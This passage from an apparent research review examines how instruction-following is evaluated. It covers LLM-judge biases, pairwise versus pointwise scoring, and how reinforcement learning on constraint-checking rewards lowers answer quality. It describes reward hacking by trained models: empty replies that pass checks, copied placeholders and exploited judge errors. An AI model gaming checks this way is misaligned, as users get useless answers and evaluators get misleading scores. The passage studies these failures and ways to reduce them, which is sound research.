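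P(the judge prefers the new answer) = σ(m + g + β·ΔL),

where m is the model's advantage over the baseline, g depends on the instruction, ΔL is the difference in length, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with ΔL set to zero. The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

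Controlling for length doesn't completely remove its influence on win rates. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied only the length requested from one model, and the model's length-controlled win rate still ranged from 23% to 29%.

Controlling for length can also remove an effect the researchers want to measure. If a user asks for at most 100 words and the draft has 250, the revision has to be shorter. Shortening it may satisfy the constraint but also lose useful detail, and both effects result from the change in length. Estimating which answer the judge would prefer at equal lengths then means considering a revision as long as the draft, which would break the word limit. Length control makes more sense when the constraint is unrelated to length, such as a banned word, and the refiner has shortened the answer anyway.

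Recent studies disagree about how much length still affects verdicts. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, at most about 0.01 for any of their 21 judges, and conclude that the bias is much smaller than in 2023. But GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024, have correlations as low as those of many newer judges, so the result may be due more to the measure or the prompt than to better judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found a bias involving verbosity in all five of its 2026 judges, so it is too early to assume that the problem has gone away.

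Formatting may matter more for constraints. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of the five judges chose text with headings, bold type and similar markdown formatting over plain prose between 73% and 97% of the time. The human rate was 57%, though it comes from two annotators and 30 pairs. A constraint that forbids lists or requires plain text removes formatting that these judges favored, so a revision that complies could lose to its draft even if it is no less useful.

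### How good are current judges?

The best current judges are much stronger than Prometheus 2. On JudgeBench, whose labels reflect objective correctness, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the label 96.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 95.6%, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o. Gemini 3.1 Pro also agreed with 95.6% of the labels across all of RewardBench. Even if all its errors were on RewardBench's LLMBar pairs, it would have judged more than two thirds of those pairs correctly, while Prometheus 2 got slightly under half right.

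These gains hardly show on MT-Bench, where each of the 21 judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, excluding ties. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-best chance-corrected score there but one of the worst scores on JudgeBench. A judge that matches human preferences on casual questions may therefore be poor at noticing definite errors, such as broken constraints.

Norman and colleagues also argue that the agreement figures flatter the judges. They recommend Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

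κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. Ties probably explain much of this drop, because the 85% leaves out pairs that people called ties and kappa appears to include them. With two equally common verdicts and no ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Current judges are therefore considerably better at picking a winner than at recognising when there isn't one, which is a weakness when so many revisions barely change the draft.

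### Comparing answers or scoring them separately

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, make the strongest case for scoring each answer separately. They simplified 400 IFEval prompts so that each had three constraints a program could check. They had GPT-4 write compliant answers and produce versions with a more assertive, wordy or flattering tone. They asked two small and two large open models to judge only whether the answers followed the formatting instructions.

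The two versions of each answer complied equally well, so the right verdict was a tie. Judges that scored the answers separately gave both the same mark in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared the answers side by side, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time and often favoured the changed version. The prompt included an instruction to ignore length, worded the same as DeCRIM's, but the smaller judges still preferred wordy answers.

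The researchers also made answers that broke one, two or all three constraints and gave them an assertive tone. In side-by-side comparisons, the judges became much worse at picking the compliant answer, especially when the other answer broke only one or two constraints. When they scored each answer separately, they were about as accurate as before. On MT-Bench, changing the tone of the losing answer reversed the preference in about 35% of pairwise comparisons and in 9% of cases with separate scores.

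Part of this robustness may come from insensitivity, since a seven-point scale can't register a small difference, whether it is an irrelevant change in tone or a missing example the user would have wanted. The MT-Bench test also didn't include a neutral rewrite, so some of the 35% may be ordinary inconsistency. No program determined which MT-Bench answer was better, so a reversal there isn't necessarily a mistake.

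Pairwise comparison can detect losses that separate scores miss. In their study of trivial bans, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured a loss of 3.5% when responses were scored separately and about 23% when they were compared side by side. A judge that sees only the revision cannot tell that the draft included a useful warning or a better joke. This matters for self-correction, where the worry is that the refiner has dropped something.

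It is less clear that comparison produces a better ranking. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that the advantage of comparing papers over rating them separately came from where the scores fell on the scale, and that it disappeared after adjusting for this. Comparisons can also form a circle, in which a judge prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C. Tripathi and colleagues found such circles in 7.6% of cases with Llama 3 70B and 10.8% with the 8B version. So even if each revision beats the one before, a developer can't assume that the third beats the original draft.

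Scoring responses separately is also subject to order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines how a judge's score depends on the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores, and rotates the list so that each score appears equally often in every position. This bias matters less when comparing a draft with its revision, as long as both are scored with the same prompt, because it will often push both scores in the same direction.

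Tripathi and colleagues recommend scoring each answer separately when judging instruction-following, and their results support this for checking whether an answer complies. Pairwise comparison is better for judging the quality of a revision, because the revision has to be at least as good as the draft. Reports should give the number of pairs, wins, losses and both kinds of tie, because a win rate alone doesn't show whether the revision made answers worse or the judge couldn't decide.

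## Does the trade-off appear when models are trained to pass constraint checks?

A critic in a pipeline affects one answer at a time, but when developers use a verifier to train a model, each verdict changes the model and so affects every answer it writes afterwards. Both methods reward answers for meeting the constraints, regardless of their quality, but training applies this pressure over many thousands of answers instead of ten rounds. If this pressure makes answers worse, the damage should be easier to see after training.

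The method is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat its higher-scoring attempts. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, typically eight or 16, and a verifier gives each one a reward. In GRPO, the algorithm that most of these studies use, the training signal for an answer with reward r is

(r − the group's mean reward) / (the group's standard deviation).

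*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report on a family of NVIDIA models, gives the example of a 300-word limit on summaries, under which a poor summary earns the full reward if it is short enough. Suppose a group contains two careful summaries of 320 words and six careless ones of 100. Each careless summary gets a training signal of +0.58 and each careful one gets −1.73, so training makes the model more careless. If all eight had met the limit, every signal would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing about which summary was best.

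### IFBench and training on verifier rewards

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench because models had learned IFEval's 25 types of constraint without getting much better at unfamiliar ones. The benchmark has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, all of which a program can check. For example, one type requires two statements for every question, and another allows only words whose length is a prime number. Most prompts add constraints to real users' requests, and annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it in 2025.

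The researchers then wrote 29 more constraint types for training, none of which appear in IFBench. They combined these with IFEval's types, attached several constraints at a time to ordinary requests, and trained models on roughly 60,000 to 100,000 of the resulting prompts. The reward depended only on whether the response met the constraints. One of the models was Tülu 3 8B DPO, an open model already trained to favour answers that win pairwise comparisons.

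The model's score on IFBench rose from 25.5 to 44.6, and its score on IFEval from 81.1 to 92.2. On the general requests in AlpacaEval 2, its win rate fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. That is a loss of more than a third, though the paper says that the training "slightly harms" this result. The model had become worse at answering people even on a test that doesn't check constraints, but it had not become much less capable in general, since its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by only about one point. When GPT-4.1 judged IFEval and IFBench answers against the request alone, it also gave higher marks to the answers from before the training.

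In one extreme failure, the user asked which price cut would bring a flower shop the most daily profit. The prompt also required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, five uses of "interview", and the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The trained model never mentioned flowers and instead repeatedly wrote the required words in bold.

### Adding a quality signal to the reward

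Pyatkin and colleagues' remedy was to add a reward model, which is a model trained on human preferences to score answers. If V is the reward from the verifier and S is the reward model's score, the mixed reward F is

F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7; F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7; F = V otherwise.

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. With one constraint worth one point, a good compliant answer earns 2, a poor compliant answer 0.5 and a non-compliant answer 0. With several constraints, quality can outweigh a missed constraint. If each is worth one point, a good answer that meets three of four earns 4, while a poor answer that meets all four earns 3.5.

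Training with the mixed reward brought Tülu to 31.6% on AlpacaEval 2, close to where it started. But its IFBench score was only 30, so it kept less than a quarter of the 19-point gain from training with the verifier alone. Shorter training may explain some of that shortfall, since the reported model had trained for 1,100 steps and runs typically lasted about 2,000.

*Nemotron-Cascade* combines the two signals differently. An answer that misses any constraint gets a reward of 0, while a compliant answer gets 1 plus a bonus between 0 and 1, based on how its reward model score compares with the rest of the group. Quality therefore affects the reward only among compliant answers. NVIDIA's researchers adopted this rule for models that reason at length before answering, after finding that using a verifier alone lowered scores on ArenaHard, a set of difficult requests on which a judge compares models'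 answers.

Their results also show the reverse trade-off, in which training on human preferences weakens constraint following. Before any training on constraints, preference training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's ArenaHard score from 71.7 to 89.9 but lowered its IFEval score from 66.3 to 45.5. Training with the combined reward then raised IFEval to 83.3 and lowered ArenaHard by only 3.6 points. A second 8B model, which can answer with or without lengthy reasoning, did about as well with the verifier alone. However, the researchers trained it on constraints only in the mode without reasoning and measured ArenaHard in the other mode, so its ArenaHard score may not reflect damage in the mode they trained.

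The order of the stages can matter too. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model on the verifier first and on human preferences later, because preference training could repair the quality with little effect on compliance. The finished model scored 82.9 on IFBench and 83.5 on the second version of ArenaHard, so a model can do well on both compliance and quality. But the earlier NVIDIA report found that this order gave much worse results, at least for the model with two modes, so neither order is a general solution.

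Other teams have found both losses and gains in quality. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on verifier rewards as a baseline, and the model's quality fell much as Tülu's had. *QUBRIC*'s own method, which uses a judge with a checklist for each request, had the opposite effect, raising quality but lowering IFEval by 1.7 points. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used programs to check constraints on length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model to check softer ones such as style and content. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded an answer only if it passed every check and a judge found that it did what the user intended.

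| Model and reward | Compliance, before and after | Quality, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B DPO, verifier only (Pyatkin and colleagues) | IFBench: 25.5 → 44.6 | AlpacaEval 2: 33.5 → 21.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO, mixed reward (Pyatkin and colleagues) | IFBench: 25.5 → 30 | AlpacaEval 2: 33.5 → 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, verifier only (Zhang and colleagues) | IFEval: 84.0 → 89.4 | ArenaHard, difficult prompts: 71.0 → 63.8 |
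| 8B reasoning model, combined reward (*Nemotron-Cascade*) | IFEval: 45.5 → 83.3 | ArenaHard: 89.9 → 86.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, programs and a judge (Peng and colleagues) | IFEval: 68.4 → 84.5 | AlpacaEval 2: 7.9 → 22.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, programs and a judge (Peng and colleagues) | IFEval: 59.9 → 75.6 | AlpacaEval 2: 16.6 → 15.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, checks and intent (Guo and colleagues) | IFEval: 79.5 → 87.4 | MT-Bench (out of 10): 8.46 → 8.57 |

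The clearest counterexample is Peng and colleagues' Tülu model, whose quality score nearly tripled. They started from a version of Tülu that had not yet been trained on preferences, so it had far more room to improve. After training, it scored about the same on AlpacaEval 2 as Pyatkin and colleagues' model did after its score fell, though the scores aren't strictly comparable because the two papers report different results for this earlier version of Tülu (7.9 and 12.4). The constraints also differed. Peng and colleagues derived most of theirs from existing answers, which rules out many unnatural demands, and more than three quarters concerned matters such as style and content. They also trained a model with only the programs, without the judge, but they report only its compliance, so it is unclear whether the judge protected quality.

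Guo and colleagues also measured reward hacking directly. They wrote trap instructions, such as a request for a blog title in the form "<<title>>", and counted how often the model copied the placeholder or used a similar trick. Checking the user's intent cut the rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. The traps detect only tricks the researchers anticipated, and an average MT-Bench score may be too coarse to show a small loss in quality.

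When a judge model supplies part of the reward, the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's errors. *Precision over Diversity* (2026) reports that models trained only on program-checked constraints consistently beat models trained on a mixture that included judge-checked ones, because the judge missed many bad answers and the models learned to exploit this. Peng and colleagues found instead that removing the judge lowered compliance, but their judge was a strong reasoning model, and replacing it with a weaker one cut the IFEval score from 84.5 to 76.9. Even a more accurate judge may reward the wrong things if its criteria are too narrow. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that, in medicine and science, even strong judges using a checklist can prefer answers that judges without one rate as worse overall.

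### Compliance and quality among frontier models

Most of these experiments used small models. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo et al., October 2026) tested frontier models on IFBench. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated, from 1 to 10, how well each answer dealt with the request, and the quality score was the average of the three ratings. Models with higher compliance tended to have lower quality scores.

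The researchers also gave the models the same requests without the constraints. All the models scored well, so their weaker results on IFBench weren't due to an inability to answer the requests. Adding the constraints lowered every model's response quality, and the most compliant models tended to lose the most. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request scored 9.33 without the constraint. When told to include exactly five numbers, it replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but scored 2.00 for quality.

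This pattern across models doesn't show that compliance causes the loss, because the models also differ in size, training data and style, any of which could affect both scores. Following a constraint can also limit the quality of an answer, so models that comply more often will tend to score lower. Suppose every model's answers score 9 when they ignore the constraint, and the best possible compliant answer scores 7. A model that complies 40% of the time will average 8.2 and one that complies 80% of the time will average 7.4, even if both write the best possible answer whenever they comply.

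That doesn't account for the DeepSeek answer, because a good explanation can easily contain five numbers. But this is one example that Yoon and colleagues chose as an illustration, and they don't report how many compliant answers were this empty. They show the models' individual scores only as points on a graph, so it is hard to judge how much the pattern depends on a few models.

Comparing two versions of one model gives better evidence. OLMo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues tested, the later version had higher compliance and lower quality. The two versions in each pair share a starting point, which rules out most of the differences found between frontier models. But the reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so the constraint checks may not have caused all of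 the loss in quality.

### Rewarding answers that suit the request

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y an answer. The probability that a good instruction-follower would write y is

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x).

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the best answer is the one that maximises

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x).

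The first term measures how well the answer fits the constraints, and a verifier is a reasonable substitute for it. The second measures how plausible the answer is as a reply to the request alone. A verifier reward leaves out the second term, so training can produce replies that nobody would write without the constraints.

The original model can supply an estimate of the missing term. Give it the request without the constraints, and measure how strongly it would have predicted each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer. The average over the answer's tokens is

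ℓ(y) = (1/|y|) × Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where |y| is the number of tokens and π is the probability the original model gives to each one. In one example, the user wants an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The original model's answer has an average of −1.25, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 29% per token. After training on the verifier alone, the model wrote one sentence about speeds close to that of light and another announcing that every sentence ends with an emoji. Its average was −5.05, or about 0.6% per token.

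Adding a bonus that grows with ℓ did not fix the problem. The small model Qwen3-1.7B learned to write long, repetitive answers, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Only 18% of its token pairs were distinct, compared with 71% before training. Its quality score was even lower than after training with the verifier alone.

Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, therefore rewards answers for being about as predictable as the original model's own. Before training, the original model writes two answers to each prompt, one with the constraints and one without. The researchers measure ℓ for both against the request alone. The constrained answer gives a lower bound, ℓ₀, and the unconstrained one gives an upper bound, ℓ₁. During training, the reward depends on where a new answer falls, with r standing for the share of constraints it meets:

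| Predictability of the answer | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | r | The answer may suit the request less well than the original model's constrained answer did |
| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | r + 0.1 if r is above 0, otherwise 0 | The answer is about as natural a reply as the original model's |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 | The answer is suspiciously predictable and may be repetitive |

(Sometimes the constrained answer turns out to be the more predictable of the two. The method then gives no bonus and applies only the upper limit.)

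This method does not measure quality directly. It relies on the original model answering the request well, and it treats a better but unusual answer as a risk. However, it adds little computation, because training normally keeps a copy of the original model anyway and no separate judge has to read the answers.

Both bounds turned out to be necessary. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on IFBench, with quality out of 10:

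| Training reward | Compliance (%) | Quality | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Verifier and plain predictability bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |

The researchers also tried the standard way of limiting damage, penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour. A penalty strong enough to bring quality back to 3.98 left compliance at 23.0%, barely above where it began. CALIF reached 28.8% compliance at about the same quality. The amount of quality lost for a given gain in compliance therefore depends partly on the reward, and some of the loss from verifier training is avoidable.

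### Where the quality goes

Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison in five set-ups: two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without lengthy reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B DPO. On average, training on the verifier alone raised compliance from 27.0% to 44.9% and lowered quality from 4.51 to 2.96. CALIF kept quality steady, at 4.59, but raised compliance only to 34.6%, less than half the gain from training on the verifier alone.

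The averages don't show whether meeting new constraints caused the damage, so the researchers sorted the answers by whether they passed the constraint checks before and after training. The DeCRIM study lacked this kind of breakdown for its revisions.

| Change in the verifier's verdict | Change in quality, verifier only | Change in quality, CALIF |
|---|---|---|
| Failed before, passed after | −2.05 | −0.28 |
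| Passed before and after | −1.26 | +0.01 |

The second row is more informative because the original model had already met these constraints, so they can't explain the fall of 1.26 points. In one such case, a user asked what a piece of code does and required that the reply repeat no word more than five times. The original model gave a clear explanation that met the constraint and scored 7. After verifier training, the model answered only "config", which also met the constraint but scored 1.

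The 2.05-point fall among newly compliant answers is harder to interpret. The earlier answers had broken a constraint, and some of the loss may be unavoidable when a model meets it. CALIF's smaller fall suggests that the unavoidable loss is small, but CALIF turned fewer failures into passes, and those may have been the easier ones. The results by type of constraint are consistent with this possibility. Constraints on individual words were the hardest for the original models, and verifier training on these produced its largest gains in compliance and its largest losses in quality, along with much shorter answers.

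In pairwise comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol preferred CALIF's answers to those from verifier-only training for every model. The win rates count a tie as half a win, and a verdict that changed with the order of the answers counts as a tie.

| Model | CALIF won | Tied | CALIF lost | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 229 | 34 | 37 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | 193 | 45 | 62 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 219 | 36 | 45 | 79.0 |
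| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 195 | 56 | 49 | 74.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 229 | 42 | 29 | 83.3 |
| All | 1,065 | 213 | 222 | 78.1 |

These margins are far too large to be chance, but the comparison leaves out the original models. The evidence that CALIF preserves quality therefore comes from separate marks, which can miss small losses. Those marks also started low, at about 4.5 out of 10, so "preserved" here means that the answers remained mediocre. None of the trained models has more than 8 billion parameters.

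CALIF's gains extended to instructions that programs can't check. On three tests in which judges apply detailed criteria, it beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while verifier-only training beat them in 14. A model can therefore get better at passing checks while getting worse at following instructions more broadly.

### From training to revision

The size of these losses is weak evidence of how much quality a pipeline that only revises would lose. Its refiner doesn't learn from the verifier, so it can produce only responses it was already likely to write. A model that was never rewarded for replying "config" would be unlikely to give that reply just because a critic found a repeated word. If the critic is accurate, the pipeline also returns compliant drafts unchanged, so it can't cause the 1.26-point loss found among answers that had passed all along.

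The newly compliant answers are closer to what a refiner produces, but a trained model writes them from scratch, while a refiner has a draft to preserve. The fall of 2.05 points also reflects both the constraint itself and habits the model acquired in training.

Those habits can still enter a pipeline through the choice of refiner. Many current models have had some training on verifier rewards, and a prompt that lists violated constraints may trigger an empty but compliant reply. This can't be what happened in DeCRIM, because Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 came out before developers began using such training for instruction following. But if it does happen in newer refiners, they may not avoid DeCRIM's losses just by being better at meeting constraints.

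IFBench includes a test that resembles a pipeline's second pass. The model receives a request, an existing answer, and then an instruction to rewrite the answer to meet a constraint. After Pyatkin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on single-turn prompts, it scored 45.9% when the request and constraint came together and 71.7% when it rewrote an existing answer. Rewriting seems to make compliance considerably easier, but the researchers didn't measure whether the rewritten answers were as good as the originals.

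## How can an evaluation separate compliance from helpfulness?

Pyatkin and colleagues would have had to define "good" before they could test whether IFBench's rewritten answers were as good as the originals. A judge can rate an answer against the request alone, the request with its constraints, or what the user was evidently trying to do, and this choice can change which of two answers the judge prefers.

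### What the judge compares the answer with

Suppose a user needs a summary of a report in no more than 50 words for a box on a form. The draft is a good 120-word summary, and the revision is a good 48-word one. A judge who sees the request without the word limit will probably prefer the draft because it covers more, even though the user can't use it.

Yoon and colleagues tested frontier models on IFBench and measured quality against the request alone. This works well for an answer such as DeepSeek's five bare numbers, because the constraint left plenty of room for an explanation. But when the constraint is a word limit, the method works badly because part of the measured loss comes from the brevity the user asked for.

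Showing the judge the constraints solves this problem, but the quality score then overlaps with any separate compliance score. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) counts violations of format, tone, scope and procedure. It also sorts answers into correct, hallucinated and abstaining, but a "correct" answer must give accurate information "while following all instructions". An accurate answer in the wrong format therefore loses on both measures, so these definitions will tend to make the two move together. In DeCRIM's test on RealInstruct, the compliance score partly measured helpfulness, because an answer that neglected the request was supposed to fail its constraints too.

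A judge who considers the user's purpose would see that the 120-word summary won't fit the form. But users rarely explain why they set a limit, so the judge has to guess. A 52-word summary would be fine for a busy reader but useless for a form that cuts off the last two words. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reduces the guesswork by having the same expert write each prompt and the criteria for judging the answers. That isn't possible with instructions collected from strangers, as in RealInstruct.

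The most informative option is to judge each pair twice, once with the constraints hidden and once with them visible. In the earlier model of a judge's preference, S = w·d·ΔC + ΔQ + b, hiding the constraints removes the credit for compliance and leaves ΔQ + b. The difference between the two results shows how much credit the judge gave for compliance. The separation is imperfect when a constraint asks for useful content, because an answer that adds that content, such as the missing facts about toasters, is better by either standard.

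*Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* comes close to this design. GPT-4o-mini compared drafts and revisions first on coherence, grammar and lack of meaningless repetition, then on those qualities plus compliance. The revisions won 64.24% of the first comparisons and 65.79% of the second. In every pair, the revision complied better than the draft, so a gain of only 1.6 points suggests that the judge missed most of the improvements or gave them little weight. The first comparison also tests quality narrowly, because a fluent revision could win even if it dropped half of what the user wanted to know.

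### Seven designs

Researchers can combine several ways of locating a loss in quality, each of which has a blind spot:

| Design | What it isolates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores for compliance and quality | Whether the two moved in opposite directions | Why they moved |
| The same request with and without the constraint | The constraint's total effect on one model's answers | Any further harm from revision |
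| A placebo revision, with no feedback about constraints | The effect of rewriting an answer at all | Harm that the constraint had already done to the draft |
| Quality change split by whether the draft and the revision pass | Whether the harm comes with successful, failed or needless repairs | Differences between the groups before revision |
| Length control | The judge's preference apart from length | Useful content lost through cutting |
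| A count of the factual claims that survive | Lost content | Whether the claims mattered, and what replaced them |
| A blinded comparison by people | Readers' preferences, free of an LLM judge's biases | Errors that readers don't notice |

An evaluation needs to score compliance and helpfulness separately, because a general quality rating is a poor substitute for checking the constraints. In *FollowBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had three experts decide whether 100 answers met all their constraints. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 88% of the time when it considered the constraints one by one, using a prompt that listed the order in which the researchers had added them. When it rated overall quality with a standard prompt, and any score above 5 out of 10 counted as compliant, it agreed 67% of the time. A better cut-off might have raised the second figure.

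The two measures can also rank models differently. WizardLM 13B, a small open model, beat GPT-3.5 on AlpacaEval by 89.2 to 86.3. But on FollowBench, GPT-3.5 handled an average of 2.9 constraints before its first failure, compared with 2.2 for WizardLM.

Researchers should ask about overall quality in its own prompt, because a single prompt that covers everything can mix up the scores. *Self-Review Framework* reports that models asked to evaluate one constraint sometimes evaluate others as well if they can see the full list. Researchers should also test the judge on both jobs, as *IF-RewardBench* (2026) does by treating constraint checks and overall comparisons as two tasks. Programs should handle counting and other checks that a rule can settle. In *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 alone agreed with people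 on 82.0% of such questions. Agreement rose to 95.4% when GPT-4 extracted the relevant text and a program applied the rule.

SustainScore, a test by Qi and colleagues, compares answers with and without constraints to measure whether models can still solve a problem under constraints that their own correct answers had already met. FollowBench extends this comparison by adding constraints one at a time, up to five. For example, one question is how US states got their names. The next version adds a requirement to write in Shakespeare's style, and the one after that adds a touch of humour. GPT-4 satisfied every constraint in 84.7% of answers with one constraint and 61.9% of answers with five. In FollowBench, Jiang and colleagues scored only compliance, but rating every answer against the original question would show how many constraints it takes for quality to begin to fall.

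*RewardBench 2* instead tries to hold quality constant by taking all the answers to a given prompt from one model, so a compliant answer isn't compared with a stronger model's non-compliant one. But one model's answers can still differ in quality, and they may be fuller when the model ignores a difficult constraint.

A placebo revision would show how much of a revision's effect on quality comes from feedback about constraints and how much comes from rewriting alone, which the DeCRIM experiment left open. The refiner would receive the same drafts and go through the same number of rounds, but the feedback would only ask it to rewrite the answer. If these revisions lost to their drafts by 4 points and the real ones lost by 14, rewriting would account for 4 points and the feedback about constraints for the other 10. Self-Refine was only a rough control of this kind.

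In another version of the evaluation, the revision instruction would name a constraint that the draft already meets. The model could then return the draft unchanged, so any loss of quality would be avoidable. This version would also measure how much a critic's false alarms reduce quality.

The placebo revisions would also make the count of surviving claims more informative. A raw count means little, as the study of trivial bans showed, because two good answers can make different claims. Comparing the share of claims that survives a real revision with the share that survives a placebo would show how much content the model dropped to satisfy the constraint.

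In a blinded comparison, human raters see both answers in random order without knowing which is the revision. The researchers still have to decide whether to show them the constraints, and the earlier arguments about what the judge sees apply here too. Blinding is imperfect because a rater who sees one answer written entirely in lowercase will guess that somebody asked for lowercase.

### One win rate with two explanations

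The split by outcome may be the most useful of these designs for a correction loop, and it needs no new answers. In an invented example, a pipeline handles 400 instructions and its critic sends back 100 drafts, of which 75 break a constraint and 25 are false alarms. The refiner repairs 60 of the 75 faulty drafts and fails on the other 15. Of the 25 false alarms, 20 still comply after revision and five now break a constraint. If the critic missed no violations, compliance rises from 325 answers out of 400 (81%) to 380 (95%).

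A judge then compares each revision with its draft on the request alone. The revision wins 30 times, loses 41 times and ties 29 times, a net margin of −11 points. Those totals fit at least two very different pipelines:

| Draft → revision | Answers | Pipeline A: won / lost / tied | Pipeline B: won / lost / tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail → pass | 60 | 26 / 13 / 21 | 12 / 36 / 12 |
| Fail → fail | 15 | 1 / 10 / 4 | 5 / 3 / 7 |
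| Pass → pass | 20 | 3 / 14 / 3 | 11 / 2 / 7 |
| Pass → fail | 5 | 0 / 4 / 1 | 2 / 0 / 3 |
| All revised answers | 100 | 30 / 41 / 29 | 30 / 41 / 29 |

In pipeline A, successful repairs win twice as often as they lose, so there is no sign of a trade-off between compliance and quality. The harm comes from the 40 revisions that did not improve compliance, which lost 28 times and won four. A more accurate critic would prevent much of that harm. In pipeline B, successful repairs lose three times as often as they win, while the other revisions mostly improve the answer. A more accurate critic would make B's margin worse, because it would remove the unnecessary revisions that happened to help.

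A researcher who looked only at the totals could also conclude that there was no effect. If wins and losses were equally likely, 71 decisive comparisons would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 41 about 24% of the time. For the repairs in pipeline B, which had 12 wins and 36 losses, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.1% of the time.

*Self-Review Framework* reports results only for revisions that improved compliance. If pipeline A were evaluated this way, its revisions would have a win rate of two thirds, excluding ties, even though revision made more answers worse than better overall. The method fairly measures how successful repairs affect quality, but not how the pipeline as a whole affects it.

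The split has two weaknesses. The groups can be small, as with the five answers here that went from pass to fail, so a study needs many more than 100 revisions. The groups also differ from the start, because the constraints a refiner satisfies are probably easier. Running a placebo revision on the same drafts would help, since researchers could then compare it with the real revision within each group. Yoon and colleagues used a similar split to study training on verifier rewards and found that quality fell among answers that went from failing to passing.

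### Benchmarks that include the request in the score

Many published evaluations have no separate score for helpfulness. Yoon and colleagues note that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures instruction following only by compliance on IFBench, and that several developers do the same in technical reports on their frontier models.

In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to isolate compliance by attaching up to 20 constraints from a common list to tasks such as writing a marketing email or an internal memo. The same constraints apply to every task, so a model's compliance depends less on how hard the task is. The researchers point out that a model can be "accurate but non-compliant, or compliant but inaccurate", but they measure only compliance. Even so, compliance is hard to separate from helpfulness, because their list requires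 a reason for every significant claim and correct details for every product feature, which most people would regard as part of a good answer.

Other benchmarks turn the request into one or more of the criteria. AdvancedIF has 1,645 conversations with an average of about six to ten criteria each, and an answer passes only if o3-mini judges that it meets every one. In one example, the user asks for hiking recommendations in the Ozarks, and the answer must list five to eight hikes in order of duration and give each duration in hours and minutes. GPT-5 scored highest, averaging 77.9% across three kinds of task.

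An answer without any hikes would fail, so a model can't pass by satisfying the formatting alone. But none of the criteria covers whether the durations are correct or the hikes are worth taking. He and colleagues deliberately avoided prompts that overlapped with other abilities, such as factual accuracy, so AdvancedIF can't detect an answer that fulfils the request badly.

ComplexBench, the benchmark by Wen and colleagues, comes closer to measuring helpfulness separately. It has 1,150 instructions and 5,306 yes-or-no questions, each about one aspect of the answer. Some questions cover keywords, format or style, while others cover "utility", which includes whether the answer completes the basic task regardless of the other constraints.

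Yoon and colleagues used these categories to test models trained only on a verifier's rewards. In Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning on, the training raised the format score from 51.5 to 55.1 but lowered the utility score from 54.9 to 50.9. With reasoning off, the format score barely changed and the utility score fell from 51.1 to 40.9. ComplexBench's main score is the share of all questions that an answer satisfies, so reporting only that score would have hidden the difference between format and utility.

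### LIFT-Bench

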